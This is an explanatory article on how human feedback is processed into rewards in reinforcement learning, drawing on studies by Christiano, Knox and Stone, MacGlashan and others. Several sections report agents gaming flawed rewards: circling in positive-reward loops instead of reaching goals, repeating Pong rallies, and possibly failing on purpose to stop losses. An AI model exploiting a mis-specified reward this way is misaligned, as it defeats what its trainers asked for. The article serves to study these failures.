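# How the processing of human feedback into rewards changes what an agent learns

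## How a human judgement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a number that grades what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher numbers. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces those numbers. This is easy for a game with a score but hard for a household robot or a chatbot, because nobody knows how to write "tidy" or "helpful" as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead gets the numbers from people, who might press a button while watching the agent, pick the better of two clips, or leave a thumbs-up under an answer.

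A thumbs-up has no built-in value, so a designer has to decide how much it is worth, which part of the behaviour it applies to, and how to treat answers that got neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats human feedback as a measurement that a designer must translate before it can change what an agent learns. Two designers can translate the same measurements differently, and their agents may then learn different behaviour. The feedback signal is the unprocessed judgement, which can be a press, a mark, a comparison, a rating or silence. A processing choice is any decision the designer makes in turning that signal into the reward the agent trains on.

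### States, rewards and returns

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines most of the basic vocabulary, which is standard. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a board or the text written so far. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each available action. After every action, the agent enters a new state and receives a per-step reward, which is the number for that one action or moment. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as a finished game or a fallen robot. Tasks with no ending are called continuing tasks.

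To compare whole runs, the algorithm adds up the per-step rewards. The total is the return, and later rewards may count for less in it. For a run of n steps:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's. Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, while a reward counts the same whenever it arrives if γ is 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices.

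When rewards come from people, the quality of the expected return depends on how their feedback is processed. The expected return is the learning objective, the quantity that the algorithm maximises. The task objective is what the person giving feedback wants the agent to do. Researchers often write as if the person had a "true" reward function in their head for the system to estimate. Metz and colleagues do too, but they add in a footnote that for many tasks no such function may exist, for instance where the judgement is a matter of taste and the person's taste is inconsistent. Even then, the two objectives can clearly differ, as when an agent scores well on the learning objective while doing something its trainer never asked for.

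### The processing choices

Between the feedback signal and the final reward, a designer faces up to six decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Giving the signal a number. A thumbs-up could be +1 and a thumbs-down −1, or 1 and 0, or +1 and −5.
2. Assigning the number to steps. Someone who presses a button may be reacting to the last action, to one a second earlier, or to the whole of the past minute.
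3. Filling in silence. A step that the person could have judged but did not might count as zero, as mild approval, or as no data.
4. Fitting a reward model, a model that learns from feedback signals to predict a score for behaviour nobody has judged.
5. Combining several signals. Scores for twenty steps, or verdicts from a million users, have to become one quantity, and a sum, an average and a minimum will rank the same behaviour differently.
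6. Rescaling. The designer may shift the scores, stretch them, clip them at a limit or bend them with some other function.

Not every system involves all six, and designers sometimes make one without noticing, by leaving a default in place.

Designers must also decide what the number measures. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast two early methods for learning from a trainer's direct praise and blame. TAMER, from 2009, treats the trainer's signal as an estimate of the return that an action leads to if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. COACH, from 2017, treats it as an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's current usual behaviour. If a trainer keeps praising an action that the agent has already mastered, the feedback is consistent under TAMER but wrong under COACH, because an action no better than the usual one should by then receive feedback of about zero.

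Each of the eight cases below isolates a different decision about how to turn feedback into a reward, so that a change in what the agent learns can be traced to that decision. The cases range from game agents that people trained at a keyboard to current language models.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most later systems build on the pipeline from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the game score or any other programmed reward. They scaled up the existing idea of learning from comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this idea to two groups who independently proposed it in 2011, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning.

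Their system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in the environment and learned from predicted rewards. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and a person chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, kept adjusting its predictions to fit all the choices so far. The system used a reward model because grading everything by hand would take people too long. An agent of this sort needs hundreds or thousands of hours of graded experience, and in these experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

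Fitting the network requires a preference model, an assumed formula that links a person's comparisons to an underlying reward. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the difference between two clips' scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the reward model scores clip A at 2 and clip B at 1, where a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards within it. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is about 73%. The penalty on the model is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if they choose B. When the person chooses B, training pushes the two scores towards each other and, if people keep choosing B, eventually past each other. Over thousands of comparisons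 the scores settle where the total penalty is lowest.

The fit also depended on several smaller processing choices. Raters could call a pair a tie or say they couldn't tell. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and discarded the "can't tell" pairs. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a score difference of 10 makes a contrary answer almost impossible, about 1 in 22,000, so a single accidental answer would be penalised heavily. With it, the predicted chance of a contrary answer never falls below 5%. The instructions to raters, printed in the appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, also settled some judgements in advance. Raters were to treat Atari clips that begin after the agent has died as average play, but any clip that might include a frame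 of the death as "definitely bad".

The method worked well, but unevenly. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, results ranged from better than ordinary training on the racing game Enduro to failure to beat the first level of Qbert. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score them, and it repeated the same rally over and over. The agent was maximising a learned reward that captured only part of the task.

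A more general reason to expect such splits is that, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the reward model is fitted to predict comparisons but then used to train an agent. It can correctly predict the comparison for nearly every pair of clips in its training data and still give the agent misleading rewards in states that none of those clips show.

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' scores, so the prediction would still be 73% if they scored 102 and 101 instead of 2 and 1. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine where zero is. Christiano and colleagues handled this with a routine step, shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero and giving them a fixed spread. Whether such a step is harmless depends on which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged.

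### Which changes leave the best policy unchanged

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales all returns in proportion, so their order does not change. It can still affect training. Christiano and colleagues gave their agents a small bonus for keeping their actions varied, and doubling the rewards without changing that bonus would halve its relative weight. In the appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, they treat setting the reward scale as interchangeable with adjusting the bonus and the learning rate.

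Adding the same constant to every step's reward often changes which policy is best. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 on each step until it reaches a goal, with γ = 1. A route of 4 steps returns −4 and a route of 10 steps returns −10, so the short route is better. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes each step worth +1. The short route then returns +4 and the long one +10, because the agent collects the bonus more times on the longer route, and the best policy is to put off reaching the goal. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, state that if a large enough constant is added to each step, the agent learns to put off the end of the episode, and if a large enough one is subtracted, it learns to end the episode as fast as it can. In a continuing task with γ below 1, the constant c doesn't change which policy is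 best, because every policy collects it forever, which adds the same c/(1 − γ) to every return.

Rewarding progress can go wrong in a similar way. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a line of positions, where every move earns a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so a rider who goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip, without limit, and has no reason to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted by Klassen, rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. They reported that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

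The repair is to charge for moving back exactly what moving forward pays. A forward move is then worth −1 + 3 and a backward one −1 − 3, and a round trip costs 2, as it did originally. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to a new state s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

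to the reward. The best policy with this addition, which the literature calls potential-based shaping, is also the best policy without it, whatever potentials the designer picks. The reason is a cancellation that Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out term by term. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving and gives it back on leaving, so everything in the middle of a run drops out:

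new return = old return + γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The last state's potential can affect which route the agent chooses, but the first state's cannot, because it is the same for every route. In one of Grześ's examples, an agent can end an episode at a goal worth 0, with a potential of 1,000, or at a goal worth 100, with a potential of 10. Once γ exceeds about 0.1, the agent earns more shaped reward by ending at the goal worth 0. The guarantee holds for episodes only if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

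That condition also shows how to make a constant bonus safe. De Asis and colleagues work out that the designer must replace the constant c on the final step with c/(1 − γ), the total discounted bonus the agent would have received by continuing forever. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 2, the agent receives 20 extra on the last step instead of 2. The return then rises by exactly 20 on both routes, from −3.44 to 16.56 for the 4-step route and from −6.51 to 13.49 for the 10-step route, so the short route still has the higher return.

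Ng and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the task, only positive multiplication and potential-based shaping are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Any other change to the reward may make a worse policy look best, though in a particular environment it may have no effect. Most of the processing choices in the list above fall outside these two classes, so determining their effects requires experiments or an argument about the specific task.

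The zero-average step of Christiano and colleagues adds a constant to every reward, which is the change that reversed the two routes. On a task where the agent can finish early, this step could determine whether it hurries or stalls. In their experiments it could do little harm, because they had already removed every episode whose length depended on the agent's behaviour, so every policy received the same shift. They had removed those episodes for an unrelated reason: ending an episode when the robot falls over would reveal that falling is bad, and they wanted human feedback to be the only source of such information.

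## Button presses used as rewards, and the choice of discount factor

The simplest feedback signal is a key press, and the simplest way to process it is to count a "reward" key as +1 and a "punish" key as −1. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, kept this coding fixed and varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent counts future rewards. Trainers could teach an agent to go straight to its goal when γ was 0, but most agents failed when γ was 1, and many walked in circles that their trainers had accidentally made rewarding.

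### From key presses to a reward model

Knox and Stone started from TAMER, their earlier method for training an agent entirely from human feedback. A person watches the agent and presses keys. TAMER turns the presses into a label for each step and fits a reward model to the labels. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted label.

The labels have to account for reaction time, because the agent may already be making its next move by the time someone has seen the last one and pressed a key. TAMER therefore divides each press among the recent steps according to how likely each is to have prompted it, in shares that sum to 1. In their grid world, a maze of square cells where each move took about 0.8 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that a press responds to something 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If a trainer presses the reward key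 0.2 seconds after a new move begins, four-fifths of the window falls in the previous move and one-fifth in the new one, so the previous move's label rises by 0.8 and the new one's by 0.2. Several quick presses add up, and trainers were told that rapid pressing sends a stronger signal. Every label starts at 0 and stays there if no press arrives.

Once a step is too old to receive more credit, its label goes to the reward model, which predicts a label for every combination of state and action. In the grid world, this model was close to a table with one entry per move per cell, except that feedback in one cell also slightly changed the predictions for neighbouring cells. The model weights recent labels more heavily than old ones because Knox and Stone expected trainers' standards to shift during a session.

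A TAMER agent considers only the predicted label of its next action, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone noticed that other researchers who trained agents with human reward had also discounted heavily. Those researchers had mostly used values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas researchers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted only about 13% as much as an immediate one. Nobody had pointed out or justified this pattern before.

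A low γ makes more work for the trainer, who has to teach every move, because the labels record which moves are right and nothing about where they lead. At a high γ, a trainer could in principle reward only arrival at the goal and leave the route to the algorithm. To find out whether this works with real people, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER. It collects labels and fits the reward model as TAMER does, but the agent plans ahead with whatever γ the experimenter sets. "VI" stands for value iteration, a standard planning method that stores a value V for each state, meaning the best return available from there, and keeps recalculating it:

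V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the predicted label and s′ is the state that the action leads to. VI-TAMER recalculated the values of all 30 cells of the maze about 40 times per move, so within a few moves of any change in the reward model, the agent's behaviour was nearly optimal under that model. If the agent still did badly at the task, the cause was the learning objective, not a failure to maximise it.

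### Positive circuits

Trainers give more praise than blame. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 of them on Tetris and 19 on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. All but one gave more positive than negative feedback, and that one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave more praise than blame. Knox and Stone also cite a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 69.8% of all feedback was positive. Of the 18 trainers in that study, 16 gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of the session, when agents usually perform worst.

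Mostly positive feedback works much like a constant bonus on every step, which can make it worthwhile for an agent to put off the end of an episode. Suppose an agent is one move away from a goal that earns +1 and ends the episode. It could instead walk around a loop of cells where the predicted labels average 0.5 per step, because the trainer once praised some of those moves. Walking the loop forever returns

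0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0 the loop is worth 0.5, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.5 the loop and the goal are both worth 1, and at any higher γ the loop is worth more. It is worth 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. In the latter case, the trainer would need to press the reward key more than 50 times for the final move to make finishing the better choice. At γ = 1 the loop's return is infinite, so no reward for finishing can match it. Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit.

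A trainer could prevent this by making sure that no circuit has a positive total reward, but Knox and Stone doubt that people can do so naturally. Someone who praises each step in the right direction and only sometimes punishes a step back has made a positive circuit, as the programmers of the circling bicycle did. Coding all feedback as negative would remove these circuits, but Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every episode ends well. If an episode could end in failure, an agent that loses reward on every step might fail on purpose to stop the losses.

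### Two experiments with episodes

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone changed γ while holding the human feedback fixed. They trained new agents on each of the reward models learned from the 19 mountain-car trainers, at 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Training lasted 4,000 episodes, each ending when the car reached the top or after 400 steps. Over the last 500 episodes, the car never reached the top with any of the 19 models at γ = 1, or with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet for every model, the predicted human reward per episode was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each agent repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. Many of the agents at γ = 1 had performed well early in training and then quickly got worse.

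These reward models came from people who had watched agents with γ at 0 and might have pressed differently if their agent had started circling. So in the second experiment, Knox and Stone had people train agents live at each γ. They recruited 10 people per value through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to teach a simulated robot frog to find water as fast as possible. The shortest route took 19 moves, and a session ended after the fifth arrival or after 300 moves. The researchers removed people with incomplete records or almost no feedback, which left some groups with fewer than 10.

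Success fell with each increase in γ. Knox and Stone plot the success rates without printing the counts, but for four of the groups the counts can be worked out from the p-values of their Fisher's exact tests, which compare success rates in small groups:

| γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the goal all 5 times | p-value against γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 |
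| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

The exact shape of the decline is uncertain because the groups are so small, but the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is far too large to be explained by chance.

Trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor. At γ = 0 everyone gave more positive than negative feedback, while at 0.99 and 1 most people gave more negative. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The adaptation wasn't enough, since at every γ the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than those that did. The ratio that separated the two groups fell as γ rose, so trainers had to be harsher to succeed.

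Knox and Stone then searched the 42 finished reward models for loops whose rewards add up to a positive total and found at least one in 35 of them (83.3%). An agent planning at γ = 1 with any of those 35 models would avoid the goal forever. Many of the 35 came from sessions at low γ in which the agent had learned the task. It could do so because a positive loop does not harm an agent that looks only one step ahead.

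### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone first published the two episodic experiments in a conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. At the end of that paper, they asked whether the results would change if the agent experienced the task as continuing. In the later article, they tested this by moving the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, instead of ending the episode. Rewards earned after the move counted towards the return of the actions before it.

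When the task is continuing, the agent no longer gives up future reward by reaching the goal. Suppose the trainer's labels average 0.6 per step on the 19-move route to the goal and 0.5 per step on a loop elsewhere, with γ at 0.99. In the episodic task, the route returns about 10.4 before the episode ends, while the loop returns 50, so the agent stays in the loop. In the continuing task, the agent can repeat the route for a return of 60, which makes going to the goal the better choice. The trainer no longer has to keep the total reward for every loop at or below zero, and only has to reward the right route more than other behaviour.

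Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment in this form, with 20 to 23 people per group after exclusions. Success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 agents reached the goal all five times, as did 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99, the best result of any group. Only 12 of 23 did at γ = 1, but an undiscounted sum makes little sense for a task that never ends, because the return can be infinite. The link between praise and failure also disappeared, and at γ = 0.9 and below, the more successful agents had received more positive feedback.

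Agents trained at γ = 0.99 were also more likely to have learned where the goal was. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the goal five times and started them from each of ten cells off the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the goal from all ten cells, and agents trained at lower values did so less often. They then blocked the usual route two cells before the goal. Of the γ = 0.99 agents, 9 of 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. An agent that has learned only which move to make in each cell cannot do this, so some agents must have learned from the labels where the goal was. The first test is weaker evidence, as Knox and Stone acknowledge, because agents trained at different values of γ may have had different amounts of practice in those ten cells.

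A further experiment, run entirely at γ = 0.99, added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Falling in ended the episode in one version of the task and sent the agent back to the start in the other, continuing version. The VI-TAMER agents again did much better in the continuing version (p < 0.0001 for reaching the goal ten times).

### When the agent updates only nearby values

VI-TAMER can recalculate every state's value because the maze has only 30 cells. In larger tasks, an agent has to focus its updates on states it might reach soon, as most reinforcement learning algorithms do. Knox and Stone imitated this with aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible 40-step paths from the agent's current cell and updates values only along those paths.

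At γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze, the agents took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER, and significantly fewer of them reached it ten times (p = 0.0001). Knox and Stone again attribute this to the positive feedback. All values start at 0, and mostly positive labels raise the values of the cells around the agent above those of distant cells it has never updated, so the agent stays where it is. Since it doesn't get near the goal, the trainer can't praise the moves that lead there. Starting all values higher would push the agent to explore, but the trainer would have to watch it ignore feedback for a long time.

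With these local updates, making the maze continuing did not clearly improve overall success, but it may have made good behaviour more stable. Among agents that completed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 relapsed in the continuing version and 7 of 9 in the episodic version, though with so few agents the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). In mountain car, where the learning algorithm also updates locally, the continuing version did significantly better at every γ from 0.3 up, but performance still dropped steadily as γ rose above 0.7.

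In the episodic version of the maze with the pit, the agents with local updates reached the goal ten times more often than the VI-TAMER agents did (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the agents with local updates, being weaker planners, were worse at finding the positive circuits. If so, better planning can make an agent's behaviour worse when the learning objective is wrong.

They advise using a low γ or making the task continuing whenever a trainer might want to teach an agent to reach a goal. For practical applications, they recommend a low γ because they had not found a way to avoid the problem with local updates.

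### Ratings from zero to ten

Knox and Stone caution that a different mapping from keys to numbers might have given different results. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested several such mappings on a robot arm learning to press a button. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of the arm, each containing one action. Half of the workers judged every clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from zero to ten. The workers weren't told that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred.

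Workers who chose between good and bad gave the same answer to a repeated clip 76.3% of the time. Those who used numbers repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points 77.7% of the time. The 76.3% and 77.7% aren't quite equivalent, because random answers would score 50% on the first measure and about 40% on the second. Either way, people contradicted themselves on roughly a quarter of the repeated clips in a very easy task. They also used the scale differently, and on average a worker's numbers differed significantly from those of 84% of the other workers in the group.

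To train a TAMER agent on these ratings, a designer has to decide which numbers count as praise. Yu and colleagues processed the same ratings in four ways:

- They subtracted 5, so that a 7 became +2 and a 3 became −2.
- They counted anything above 5 as positive and everything else as negative.
- They counted a rating as positive if it was above the average of the person's recent ratings, using a window of 20.
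- They used their own method, STEADY, which sorts each person's ratings into a high group and a low group and then weights them.

STEADY begins by splitting a person's first 20 ratings at their average into a positive and a negative group. It then puts each new rating into whichever group leaves the two further apart, so a 7 from someone who mostly gives 9s may count as negative. A rating counts for more if it falls on the side of its group away from the other group, and for less if it falls on the side towards it.

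The researchers trained a separate agent on each person's feedback under each method and ran every agent ten times on the real robot. They scored the agents with a programmed reward that could range from −50 to 14. On average, agents trained with STEADY scored 5.12 points higher than those trained by subtracting 5, 4.99 higher than those trained with the fixed cut-off, 6.07 higher than those trained with the moving average, and 4.22 higher than those trained on good-or-bad judgements. Asking for numbers instead of a plain good or bad therefore improved average scores only when STEADY processed the numbers. The result comes from one simple task, and the researchers who ran the test also invented STEADY. The workers rated recordings, so they could not react to what their own agent learned.

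Yu and colleagues subtracted 5 because TAMER performs poorly when all the feedback is positive, even though its γ is 0 and it cannot get stuck in a positive circuit. This is probably because an untried action keeps its initial prediction of 0. If even a bad action earns a 2, the agent will prefer it to a better one it has never tried.

### Presses that depend on the agent's current policy

STEADY treats a changed rating of the same behaviour as noise, but trainers sometimes mean something by the change. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50, where negative values stood for scolding and a mild electric shock, and positive values for praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was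 actually scripted. In the third and last episode, it always took a detour around the forbidden area. In the first two episodes, some trainers saw it walk straight through the area, some saw the same detour, and some saw the best route.

Every trainer saw the same first step in the last episode, but their feedback differed with what they had seen the dog do before. On average, trainers whose dog had crossed the forbidden area gave the step +9.8, those who had already seen the detour twice gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. Responses varied widely within each group, but the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically significant. Methods like TAMER assume that an action in a given state has one correct label, and under that assumption these trainers contradicted each other.

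MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is closer to an action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its current policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows its current policy from the start. An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which the sign of an action's advantage changes as the agent learns. With invented numbers, suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5 and deserves punishment. The advantage of the best action falls from about 10 to about 0. This would explain why trainers often give less feedback as an agent improves, although they may also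 be getting tired.

Their algorithm, COACH, applies each press directly to the policy:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy's adjustable parameters are θ, and π(s, a) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes that action more likely, α sets the size of the adjustment, and f is the feedback. Praise makes an action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. COACH has no reward model and does not add up future rewards, so the trainer has to consider an action's later consequences when judging it.

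In a simulated comparison, performance depended heavily on whether the algorithm suited the feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues used a small grid world in which a program, rather than a person, gave one of three kinds of feedback. When it gave +1 for each correct move and +5 at the goal, TAMER and COACH both learned the task. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises discounted reward, did badly at γ = 0.99 because of positive circuits. An agent that kept stepping forward and back earned 1 and 0 in turn, for a discounted total of about 50, ten times the reward for reaching the goal. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER was still failing after 100 episodes in 29% of its runs. Under ordinary programmed rewards, Q-learning did well, TAMER could fail, and COACH learned reasonably well only after the researchers let each reward affect earlier actions too.

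The researchers also trained a wheeled robot with a camera to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. The trainer had co-written the paper and used techniques that suit COACH, so this was more a demonstration than a fair comparison. The experiment did expose a fault in TAMER. The team rewarded the robot with many rapid presses for staying still when it saw the ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with one press, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large label for staying still, so a label of 1 lowered that prediction until it was below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive press makes the rewarded action more likely.

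*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to policies represented by neural networks. The original proof that COACH reaches at least a local optimum holds if the feedback equals the advantage. A trainer would have to know the agent's policy to give exactly that feedback, but in practice can only estimate the policy by watching the agent.

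## What to assume when the trainer says nothing

People who judge an agent step by step leave many steps unjudged. A trainer might stay silent because an action was fine, because it was wrong but not worth a scolding, or because they were looking away. In Knox and Stone's maze, a move without a key press kept a seemingly neutral label of 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that it is unclear what a learner should do with a 0. It is higher than −1, so perhaps the agent should keep the action, but it is lower than +1, so perhaps the agent should try something else. The right answer depends on what the trainer meant, and designers usually have to guess. The same ambiguity arises when chatbot users read an answer without voting on it.

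### Presses as evidence about actions

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested two such guesses in a small version of Pac-Man, using the judgements of 26 people. The agent learned from the game's score by Q-learning and from the human judgements by policy shaping, which treats praise as evidence that an action is right, not as a reward. Praise makes a move more likely but adds nothing to the return, so a trainer cannot create a positive circuit by praising too much.

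The method assumes that a teacher judges each action correctly with probability C. If Δ is the number of "correct" presses minus the number of "bad" presses for an action in a given state, then

P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule. It assumes even starting odds and independent presses. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7. One "correct" press makes the probability 0.7, and two make it 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. One "bad" press makes it 0.3. With no presses, or equal numbers of each kind, Δ is 0 and the probability stays at 0.5.

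To choose a move, the agent multiplies this probability by the probability Q-learning gives the move, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose Q-learning still gives Pac-Man's four moves equal probabilities, and the teacher watched one of them in silence. If the agent ignores silence, it picks that move 25% of the time. Counting the silence as a "correct" press raises this to 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.5), or about 32%, and counting it as a "bad" press lowers it to about 17%.

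### What teachers heard about silence

Each teacher played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised on one video. They then judged two five-minute videos of games that the researchers had played, pressing one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused briefly after each move to give them time to respond. These first instructions did not mention silence, and on average teachers were silent 30% of the time.

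The researchers had already divided the teachers into two groups of 13, matched for skill at the game and for how much feedback and praise they gave. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, so these teachers could stay silent when it played reasonably well and should press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one. They told the other group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, so these teachers could stay silent when it played poorly and should press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the same two videos again, flipped left to right so they would not look familiar. Because everyone judged the same moves, differences in the data could not come from some teachers having seen better play.

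Cederborg and colleagues trained agents on each teacher's presses for 1,000 games at a time. Winning was worth 500 points, dying cost 500, each food pellet earned 10 and each time step cost 1. Because Q-learning eventually masters these boards without help, they averaged the agent's performance over all 1,000 games, which rewards fast learning:

| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
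| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

On Board 3, telling teachers that silence meant "good" removed most of the benefit of having a teacher. These teachers were supposed to reserve praise for the best moves, so their presses probably gave the agent less evidence about moves that were merely good. Everyone received the open instructions first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the drop from the third row, but not the gap between the two groups. The paper reports 95% margins of at most about 7 points, but it treats each of a teacher's 30 training runs as a separate sample. With only 13 teachers per group, those margins understate how much the result depends on who took part.

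The simulated teacher did worse than people because it approved only moves that matched its own winning policy and criticised the others, including moves that would also have won. People accepted several good strategies.

### How the learner read silence

In a separate test, Cederborg and colleagues used the same judgements, which people had given under the open instructions, to train agents that differed only in whether they treated silence as "good", as "bad" or as no evidence. Agents that treated it as "good" learned faster on both boards. The researchers then tested each treatment of silence with each of the two later instructions. Even when teachers had been told that silence meant "bad", agents did better if they treated it as "good".

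Cederborg and colleagues considered the explanation that people naturally use silence as approval, whatever their instructions, but they also ran a check that weakens it. They replaced the human judgements with the label "good" for every move in the videos, then with "bad" for every move. The all-good labels worked significantly better. A random player almost always dies in this game, while the player in the videos sometimes won, so almost any rule that nudged the agent towards the recorded moves, including reading silence as approval, would have helped it early on. If the recordings showed bad play, the same rule could steer the agent towards mistakes.

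They would need tasks with different mixes of good and bad play to separate the two explanations. They also suggest fitting the interpretation of silence to each teacher, since it might mean "acceptable" from one person, "wrong but not serious" from another, and nothing from a third.

### Inferring each trainer's habit

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a learner that does this. Their model describes a trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. If they think the action was right, they withhold praise with probability μ⁺, and if they think it was wrong, they withhold punishment with probability μ⁻. Silence can then arise after a correct judgement or a mistaken one:

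P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A trainer who misjudges 10% of actions, withholds 10% of praise and withholds 90% of criticism is silent after 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of right actions and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of wrong ones, so silence suggests that the action was wrong. If the trainer instead withholds 90% of praise and 10% of criticism, the two percentages swap and silence suggests that the action was right. If the trainer withholds both equally often, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions and carries no information.

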